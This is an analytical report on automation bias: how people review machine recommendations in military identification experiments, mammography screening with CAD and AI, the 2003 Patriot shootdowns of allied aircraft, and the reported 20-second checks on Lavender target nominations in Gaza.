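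High stakes do not reliably make people resist a machine. The Israeli participants held back most when many civilians were at risk, but Holbrook's participants had just seen photographs of dead or endangered civilians and still deferred to the robot. The difference may lie in their tasks. An officer can decline to approve a strike without saying who is in the building, whereas Holbrook's participants had to choose between "enemy" and "civilian", and the robot suggested one of the two. Doubt leads to refusal when refusing is easy, but it can lead people to accept the machine's answer when they must give one and have little evidence.

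### What answers without consequences can show

Participants in these experiments knew that their decisions would not kill anyone. The cadets earned their bonus for finishing, whether or not their answers were right, and the median cadet took 12 minutes. Real analysts have more reason to check, but in war they also face pressures that a survey leaves out, such as a queue of other files, a commander who wants an answer, anger at the enemy, and fear that a target they reject will later kill their own soldiers. Nobody can tell from the survey alone which of these influences would be strongest.

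The advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was also unlike that of any system an army would use, because it was right only about half the time. Participants saw about ten recommendations and had no time to get used to a machine that is nearly always right, which is when the laboratory studies suggest people stop checking. The surveys therefore probably underestimate how much reviewers come to rely on their software. They also leave out omission errors. Kahn and colleagues note that their participants never had an opportunity to correct something the AI had failed to mention.

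Results also depend on who takes part. Horowitz and Kahn defended using the public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect soldiers to identify aircraft differently. But the cadets later scored 77 per cent in practice, against 52 per cent for the young public, and followed wrong advice less than half as often. Cadets may be just as poor a guide to intelligence analysts, who are older, do this work daily and have learned what their own software tends to get right. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, with officers later in their careers and with other branches of the armed forces.

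Within those limits, surveys can show that a single feature changes behaviour. Because the researchers assigned the claim about testing at random, the cadets' response to it is probably a real effect and not an accident of who took part. An army could reasonably expect such a claim to matter in its own targeting cells, though not by the same amount. The Israeli result on extra source data is less certain, because it seems to rest on comparing the second experiment, which included the data, with the first, and the two may have differed in other ways. An army could not use any of these studies to estimate how often its own reviewers would catch errors.

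Every participant in the aircraft experiments also answered alone, with no superior and no standing orders. Kahn and colleagues note that a force could instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Reviewers who obeyed would approve wrong targets even if they had no bias themselves, and a survey of individuals would not reveal the cause. Kahn and colleagues suggest that researchers could study this in laboratory experiments with whole teams.

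## Radiologists and computer-aided mammography

Radiologists have checked a machine's flags on mammograms in their daily work since the late 1990s, and cancer registries record what later happened to the patients. Breast screening therefore probably provides the longest public record of experts judging whether a machine is right.

Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms. About five or six in every 1,000 turn out to have cancer. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on the image, or mammogram, that resemble a tumour. The radiologist dismisses each mark or recalls the woman for more tests, and a biopsy settles the doubtful cases. If the radiologist misses a cancer, it may come to light before the woman's next screening, and is then called an interval cancer. Researchers can use the biopsy results and interval cancers to calculate sensitivity, the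 share of cancers that radiologists detect, and specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly send home.

### Early promise and an expensive disappointment

US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system in 1998 after promising results on test sets, which are collections of old mammograms with known answers. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, from 2003, is a typical test-set study. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 that earlier readers had passed as clear although the women later developed cancer. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1 per cent of their readings of those 31, up from 32.2 per cent without it. They also recalled healthy women in 23.9 per cent of readings, up from 16.9 per cent, and all 19 recalled more women when they used CAD.

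A test set in which a quarter of the women have cancer makes that tradeoff look better than it would be in a clinic. If five in every 1,000 women had cancer, the same changes would mean finding about one more cancer and recalling about 140 more healthy women for every 2,000 screened.

In 2002 Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, raised its payments for using computer-aided detection (CAD) software, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74 per cent of the screening mammograms of women in the scheme. Results in ordinary practice were poor. At seven centres that introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the change and 4.20 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Radiologists had to dismiss nearly 2,000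 false marks for every mark that pointed to a cancer.

A larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres found less harm but still no benefit. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, recalls rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent at the centres that adopted CAD, and sensitivity did not change.

CAD did not improve detection on digital mammograms either. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 American radiologists read about 496,000 digital mammograms with CAD and 130,000 without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways found 83.3 per cent of cancers with CAD and 89.6 per cent without it. That comparison covers only some of the radiologists, and clinics may have used CAD more on difficult cases, so the evidence that CAD did harm is weaker than the evidence that it brought no gain. By 2012 CAD was nevertheless routine in American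 screening, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

### When the software is wrong

Averages can hide large effects in both directions. A British trial of computer-aided detection (CAD) had shown no net effect in its standard analysis. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues at City University London followed it up in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). They focused on cancers that the software had failed to mark, sometimes because it had marked other parts of the image instead (*Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, 2005). Some readers missed these cancers. Alberdi told the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope that "the computer was biasing people's decisions".

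In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed a trial of computer-aided detection (CAD), using data from 50 readers and 180 mammograms. They found that CAD improved some decisions and worsened others, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. Because the usual assessments can miss such effects, they developed a statistical method to separate the two.

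Later experiments support Alberdi's finding. *The message matters* reviews them and reports that a correct mark reduces misses, but that when the software fails to mark a cancer, people miss it more often than they would without the software. This is an omission error, because the reader treats an unmarked area as free of cancer. Wrong marks also produce more false alarms, which are commission errors.

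CAD marks leave the radiologist to decide how serious a finding is. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested software that appeared to make that judgement. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers chose a rating to show with each image, and the radiologists believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

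The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The last column applies the earlier formula, treating each suggested rating as a nomination and assuming that 10 per cent of the suggestions are wrong.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Wrong share of accepted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | at most 10.1% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | at most 9.3% |
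| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | at most 6.9% |

The last column gives upper limits because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion and then chose another wrong rating still counts as incorrect. The least experienced group may still have added nothing to the software's accuracy, since they rejected about a fifth of its correct suggestions and possibly little more than a fifth of its wrong ones.

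The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the software's suggestion was wrong. Experience helped most when the software rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. This error is the most like a wrong target nomination, because the software presents something harmless as dangerous. Dratsch and colleagues scored how strongly such suggestions raised each group's ratings, and the averages were 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. Inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings, AuntMinnie reports, which fits the survey finding that people defer more when they cannot judge for themselves.

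*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, praises the experiment's design but warns against applying its figures directly to practice. The AI was simulated, and a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms would be unlikely to reach a clinic. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of these ratings the radiologists would have got wrong on their own. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included unaided readings of brain scans. It found that false AI alerts strongly swayed inexperienced readers but did not change very experienced readers' share of clear results.

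### Modern AI and a different job for the reader

The software now entering screening is much more accurate than CAD. Under CAD, the radiologist searched every image and the software added marks to consider. Newer systems also influence how much human attention each examination receives.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to mammography screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and had 44 per cent less reading to do.

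The most important result comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026), which reported rates of interval cancer, meaning cancer diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. This showed that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, but the difference could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

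Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the additional cancers found at screening. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening instead of 5.0 would still have raised sensitivity to about 78 per cent. Some of the extra cancers might have appeared only years later, or never harmed the woman. The expert panel thinks most were worth finding, since they were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial tested the whole screening arrangement, so its results do not show how often radiologists corrected the software.

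The German PRAIM study, reported by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 462,000 women and 119 radiologists. The radiologists decided for each examination whether to use AI. The research team included staff of Vara, which makes the software.

Vara's software tags the examinations it scores as least suspicious as "normal", which covered 57 per cent of them. It also has a "safety net" for the 1.5 per cent it scores as most suspicious. The radiologist first reads these without help. If the radiologist judges one unsuspicious, an alert shows the suspicious area, and the radiologist must accept or reject it.

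Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts. The 1,077 they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnosed cancers. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though German programmes use two readers and the second might have found some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were for cancers, and the researchers plan to look for them two to three years after the screening.

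After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women in both groups. The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations tagged normal and their old software for the rest, so the two groups differed from the start. In the raw counts, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0, and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 against 38.4. The Swedish trial, which assigned women at random, is therefore better evidence that AI-supported screening works.

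The "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged normal, or about 13 per 100,000. Where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. Both groups referred about 5 per cent of these examinations for further discussion, so radiologists using the viewer did not simply accept the tag. The numbers are small, and differences between clinics could explain the gap. If the tag did cause it, the AI group missed about 16 cancers that it would otherwise have found, far fewer than the 204 it found after radiologists accepted the software's alerts.

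Eisemann and colleagues write that such labels "may exploit automation bias" to reduce needless recalls. They expect the alerts to limit automation bias, because the radiologist forms a judgement first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, which removed the AI's influence by never showing radiologists its result. A high AI score sent the examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything.

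One software upgrade improved the detection of cancers that radiologists had already caught, with no measurable gain on those they had missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. The share of interval cancers, which screening had missed, that received the top score stayed at about 45 per cent.

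### How far the comparison with targeting holds

Radiologists and targeting analysts are both trained specialists who work quickly through large numbers of cases. In both jobs, software marks or sorts the material before a person decides. The cases that matter most are also rare in both, and rarity alone makes people more likely to miss them.

Almost every CAD mark was false, so radiologists got used to dismissing marks, whereas reviewers will get used to accepting nominations if targeting software is right nine times in ten. CAD's extra false alarms are therefore a poor guide to targeting. The "normal" tag in Germany is a closer match, because it is nearly always right and the radiologist has to find the exceptions. The Dratsch experiment is also close, because the software proposed a conclusion and the radiologist had to overrule it when it was wrong.

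Radiologists also work from better evidence than targeting reviewers do. When software marks a spot, the radiologist can examine it, often beside the same woman's earlier images. A targeting reviewer who doubts that a man belongs to an armed group may have only the data that produced the nomination. If Dratsch's radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions with the image in front of them, a reviewer with little evidence is unlikely to do better, unless knowing that people may die makes that reviewer more careful than a radiologist in an experiment.

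Radiologists and target analysts differ less in review time than it seems. In Germany, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal, less than the 20 seconds that journalists reported for Lavender. They spent 30 seconds when there was no tag and 99 when the safety net was involved. A short reading can be adequate when four images hold nearly all the evidence and nobody has to act immediately, since the woman's case may stay open for a couple of weeks while others review it.

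Later steps in breast screening correct many mistakes. In the AI group of the German study, radiologists sent 32,341 examinations that a first or second reader had found suspicious to a consensus conference, where at least three doctors usually discuss the images. The conferences recalled 11,603 women, of whom 2,843 had biopsies after further tests and 1,679 had cancer. About 95 per cent of the suspicious examinations were therefore false alarms, which the programme could tolerate because they usually led to anxiety and another appointment. After a commander approves a strike, no further test like the biopsy checks whether the target was correctly identified.

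Screening also has an independent second reader in many countries, whereas several people may approve a target using the same folder. Radiologists receive feedback on their performance, at least once a year at all seven American centres that adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. Feedback did not prevent the fall in specificity, but researchers could discover it because registries linked mammograms to later diagnoses. A strike, by contrast, may destroy the evidence that would show whether the nomination was right.

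Most of these differences make the radiologist's task easier, so for targeting, the failures in mammography are stronger evidence of risk than the successes are of safety. MASAI's result depended on software that researchers had tested against known diagnoses, on a second reader for the riskiest images and on follow-up of every woman who went home.

Even with those advantages, software can need adjusting when it is used at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system found more cancers than the first human reader in old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (54.1 per cent against 43.7). When researchers then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they had to reset its threshold because the incoming images differed so much from the earlier ones. An army that takes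 targeting software from one city to another may face the same problem, without diagnoses to use in setting the new threshold.

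## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

Unlike radiologists, armies seldom learn for certain whether they identified a target correctly. Two exceptions came during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot missile system mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Both governments investigated. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

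A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where a small crew watches a screen. The software tracks objects in the air, estimates what each one is from how it flies, and displays a symbol for it. It can also send a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode the system launches only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it launches unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

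Sources give different dates for the shootdowns, mainly because of time zones. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, puts the loss of the Tornado at 2348 GMT on 22 March, or 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait. The F-16 incident happened on 24 March. US Central Command, which ran the war, dates the loss of the F/A-18 to 2 April. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a user-edited page, gives 0045 local time on 3 April, which was still 2 April GMT.

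### The British Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Tornado did not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and the crew fired.

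The crew's main check was the IFF query, but according to the Ministry of Defence, the software already used a missing IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as a hostile missile. The crew were therefore confirming the machine's conclusion with some of the same evidence it had used, as an analyst does when rereading the software's own evidence. The battery could query Mode 4, the encrypted IFF signal, but lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry treated the missing codes as a contributory factor. However, it considered a power failure the most likely reason the Tornado did not reply, and that might have disabled Mode 1 too.

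A wider view of the airspace could have helped, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The RAF inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a figure of less than ten seconds, but the RAF's investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses, so their figure is probably more reliable. They also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, although waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile.

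The published summary of the inquiry does not give the battery's firing mode. The inquiry's description of the battery as operating "autonomously" refers to its poor link with headquarters. Hawley and colleagues write that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode during the war, but the software had classified the Tornado as a different kind of missile. The crew did not need approval from above to launch, because the rules let a battery fire in self-defence. Central Command concluded that the crew had followed those rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

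### The American F-16

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a Central Command statement carried by Fox News. The pilot was right that a radar was tracking the aircraft but mistook the radar for an Iraqi one.

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to see the display or stop a launch. StrategyPage gives no source for this account. The official summary of Patriot's performance in the war does not mention it, and does not give the battery's mode, what its screen showed or how long the pilot had to decide.

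### The American F/A-18

Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, units put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch, but this precaution contributed to the next shootdown.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala on their way back to their carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the fighting, detected what seemed to be the same missile and judged that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Because the reports agreed, the operators became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

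According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle from the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer wanted the batteries to prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. Two missiles destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Post reports that the centre ordered the launch, which could be how Central Command understood the same order. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news story and so a weak source, adds that soldiers broke the procedures for making launchers ready.

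The two accounts also differ on what the screens showed. Central Command found that operators had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley wrote much the same in 2007, but in 2017 he said that radar interference had created a false missile track. The interceptors, which carry their own radar, found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, an operator could have studied the track without seeing anything that looked like an aircraft. Neither account specifies how long the operators had, but Hawley notes that ballistic missile attacks often leave too little time to ask a higher command for permission.

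### What the investigators concluded

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed allied aircraft, which gives the Army Research Laboratory's figure of 18 per cent. In the earlier formula, this is the share of approved targets that were wrong. Because the public reports do not count the false tracks that crews ignored, the figure does not measure the software's error rate or how many errors crews caught.

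Friendly aircraft made up such a high share of Patriot engagements partly because Iraq fired few missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the nine missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition flights. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 flights. If Patriot had engaged 100 missiles and made the same two mistakes, friendly aircraft would have made up about 2 per cent of its engagements.

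The Board concluded that Patriot's methods suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. Its operation was largely automatic, and the Army had "trained [operators] to trust the system's software". The Board recommended giving operators more control.

The RAF's inquiry had reached a similar view of the training. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats rather than on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. The inquiry also criticised the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. The criteria covered weapons from around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

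Hawley, who led the Army Research Laboratory's work on the shootdowns, traces them to "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions, and armies adopt the results, without enough thought about the people who must work with them. Operators are then left with whatever the machine cannot do. He writes that Patriot's developers paid little attention to which tasks remained, whether people could do them, how to train people for them, or how reliable the crew and software would be together. The developers assumed, without testing this, that operators would compensate for the software's known classification errors.

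Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where tracks are harder to tell apart. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when units used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. Later tests showed the software misclassifying objects. Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft in exercises in March 2000 and April 2002. Hawley found that operators' training did not cover such problems.

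Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he already had a firm opinion when he began. His team also set out to explain how the Army had got into this position, not to reconstruct what each operator was thinking. But five months before his team first reported, the RAF's inquiry had criticised the Army for training crews to trust the system, which makes that part of his case more credible.

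### Other explanations

Central Command blamed the Tornado's loss on its failed IFF equipment. The RAF's investigators agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch, but they listed seven other contributory factors. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" across the war, as it had in many exercises. A missing reply was therefore weak evidence that an object was hostile, and a crew who knew this would have had more reason to hesitate before firing.

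An IFF failure does not explain a false missile track. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), MIT physicist Theodore Postol suggests that batteries picked up signals from one another's radars and displayed objects that did not exist. John Pike, a defence analyst, says the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. Postol also suspects the interceptors' homing equipment, because the interceptors turned sharply to reach the aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing, blames the software. None of them took part in the official investigations, but Postol's explanation fits Hawley's account of the F/A-18.

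Communications failures isolated the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and the Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". In the F/A-18 case, though, communication between the batteries and the command centre spread the mistake. The Board proposed sharing more data. This would help if the data came from different kinds of sensor, such as a radar aircraft that was already tracking the jets, but another Patriot radar prone to the same interference would add little.

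Having too many batteries may also have contributed to the shootdowns. American forces deployed up to 40 and their allies another 22. According to MIT Technology Review, the Defense Science Board considered this excessive and blamed poor intelligence about Iraq's strength. In its public summary, however, the Board says only that the deployment was large and gave Patriot millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Extra batteries would make interference and mistaken identity more likely, but they would not explain why the crews failed to catch the errors.

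### How much automation bias explains

Automation bias in the strict sense means neglecting contrary evidence, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none when it fired. The crew could have gained some by waiting but had been trained to engage early. Trusting the symbol was reasonable if nobody had told the crew how often the software misclassified objects. The Army had test results showing these errors, so the charge of excessive trust fits the Army better than the crew.

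The Patriot operators who shot down the F/A-18 also had reason to believe what they saw, since two batteries and the command centre seemed to agree. The launch then resulted from a misunderstanding about the firing mode. An officer who doubted the track and wanted the launchers ready only as a precaution could have given the same order, with the same result.

An Army board found that this officer had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. The finding, if correct, would be the strongest sign of automation bias in either shootdown. Hawley, who argues elsewhere that automation bias contributed to both, rejects the finding as hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. If the crews had no contrary evidence, though, automation bias in the strict sense cannot explain their actions.

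McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the Tornado shootdown, argues that many accident investigations stop once investigators find an operator to blame. He looks at how the aircraft, the battery and the commands above them interacted. Working IFF equipment, narrower criteria or a short delay would each probably have saved the Tornado, so it makes little sense to assign a percentage of the outcome to automation bias. Trust in the software helps explain why the crew did not catch a mistake caused by other failures.

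### Iran Air 655

People often contrast Patriot with the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew misread what the ship's Aegis system had identified correctly. The Navy's investigation largely supports this account. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while sailors reported that it was descending and sending a military one.

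Aegis recorded the aircraft's altitude and received its code, but it did not identify the aircraft as civilian. People had to infer what it was from the altitude and code. The crew misread or misreported correct data, so this was not a case of algorithm aversion, in which they would have overruled a correct recommendation.

The Vincennes already had the evidence on board that could have saved the airliner. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was missing most of the evidence it needed, or would have received it only by waiting. More scepticism about the software might have helped the Patriot crew, but it would not have corrected the mistake on the Vincennes. Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes in the Army's documents on how well soldiers could work with Patriot, although specialists had discussed the case widely.

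### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again during the war, and no more ballistic missiles needed to be intercepted. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), it requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, without the drawbacks of putting launchers on standby. The Army also increased oversight of launch decisions and taught operators to question the software's classifications, though Hawley thought their training was still too short. He reported that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during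 a 2006 test of upgraded Patriot software. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

Other systems still have the same problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18, whose crew ejected. According to Task & Purpose, Navy investigators called the incident "preventable". Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account of the investigators' report in which the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

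### Missile crews and targeting analysts

Like the Patriot crews, a targeting analyst may have only the machine's own data to check its conclusion against. When several officials approve the same flawed folder, their agreement resembles that of the F/A-18 operators. Hawley writes that the American requirement for "positive human control" of such weapons can in practice mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". An army could just as easily satisfy a rule that a person must approve each nomination.

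In other ways the analyst has the easier job. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought a missile was about to hit them, whereas an analyst who takes longer to check a depot is seldom in immediate danger. In automatic mode, Patriot could fire if the crew did nothing, but a nominated target is not struck until someone approves it. The analyst's position is closer to the crew's when the target is fleeting, such as a rocket launcher about to fire.

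Waiting helps an analyst less than it would have helped the Patriot crew. A few more seconds of radar tracking would probably have shown that the Tornado was not a missile, but a file on a suspected militant does not change unless someone collects more information.

The Army also learned of its mistakes quickly because the victims were allies, and an air force investigates when one of its aircraft fails to return. A force that strikes the wrong houses could have an error rate as high as Patriot's without knowing it.

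## Review times reported from Gaza, Iran and other recent campaigns

Armies rarely publish how long their reviewers spend on a machine-nominated target. Most public information comes from officers who spoke anonymously to journalists and from officials who were promoting or defending the software. The most quoted figure, 20 seconds, came from one Israeli officer describing one step of the work early in the Gaza war.

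### The 20-second check in Gaza

*Lavender* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, is based on accounts that six Israeli intelligence officers gave the journalist Yuval Abraham. All six had used AI to find targets during the war. The investigation appeared on 3 April, according to Fortune (2024).

The officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had recommended a similar machine in a book. His examples of incriminating characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

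A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each nomination, handled dozens a day, and confirmed only that the person was a man, which he could tell quickly from the voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was probably a mistake, because neither group has women in its military wing. Several sources described this as the only check on junior suspects, but only B. said how long it took.

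Listening for a male voice can catch a woman whom the software nominated by mistake, but almost no other errors. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. If one in ten of the wrong nominations were a woman, a reviewer who never misheard a voice would catch 10 per cent of the errors, and the share of wrong targets would fall only from 10 to 9.1 per cent.

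B. added that approval still required an examination of collateral damage. Other software tracked the man to his family home, and officers chose the bomb and considered how many civilians a strike might kill. By the officers' account, nobody at these later steps checked again whether he was a militant, so the steps would not have caught more cases of mistaken identity.

Automation bias explains only part of this. B. said that officers checked the machine's output at first and stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time, which resembles the decline in attention that psychologists describe. But the sources also said that the army had approved the lists wholesale, asked officers to treat them almost as orders, and did not require them to look at the raw intelligence. A sceptical reviewer who followed those instructions would have let through the same errors. Another officer defended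 the policy, saying it was worth an analyst's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant.

Later retellings have made the 20-second figure look better supported than it is. The Guardian published a parallel report, part of which survives in Magzter's *The Machine Did It Coldly Israel Used AI To Identify 37000 Targets*, but it drew on the same six officers and the same remark. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up from the same month, attributes the remark to "intelligence officers", although only one officer made it.

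### Where the 37,000 names and the 10 per cent come from

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. B. called this the peak and said the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. He said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. The figure is therefore the size of the list at one setting, not the number of people that reviewers examined or the air force attacked.

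According to the sources, the error rate comes from the army's own check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred nominations by hand and found that 90 per cent of the people were affiliated with Hamas. If the sample held 300 names, the true error rate could be between about 7 and 13 per cent because of sampling error alone. Lowering the threshold afterwards would have raised the error rate.

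Affiliation is also a looser test than the legal one. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct nominations. It is not known whether they looked at anything beyond the data Lavender had used.

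The officers disagree about how long the practice lasted. The sweeping approval came about two weeks into the war, but a source called E. said that mass strikes on junior men happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground forces entered Gaza, the target list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. Depending on which source is right, officers may have used the 20-second check for only a few days or for thousands of strikes.

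### What the Israeli military denies

The IDF disputes much of this account. In its response, published by the Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and said others misunderstood its directives and the law, without specifying which were which. It described Lavender as simply a database and said that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, whereas two of +972's sources said the army had set a fixed allowance of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Four days after the investigation appeared, an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about targets (UPI, 2024).

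The two accounts differ partly because the IDF describes what its directives require and B. describes what he says officers did. Both could be accurate if commanders relaxed the directives or staff ignored them. The IDF did not answer B. directly in its statement to the Guardian, which omits how long reviews of junior suspects took in October 2023 and what analysts had to open before approving one.

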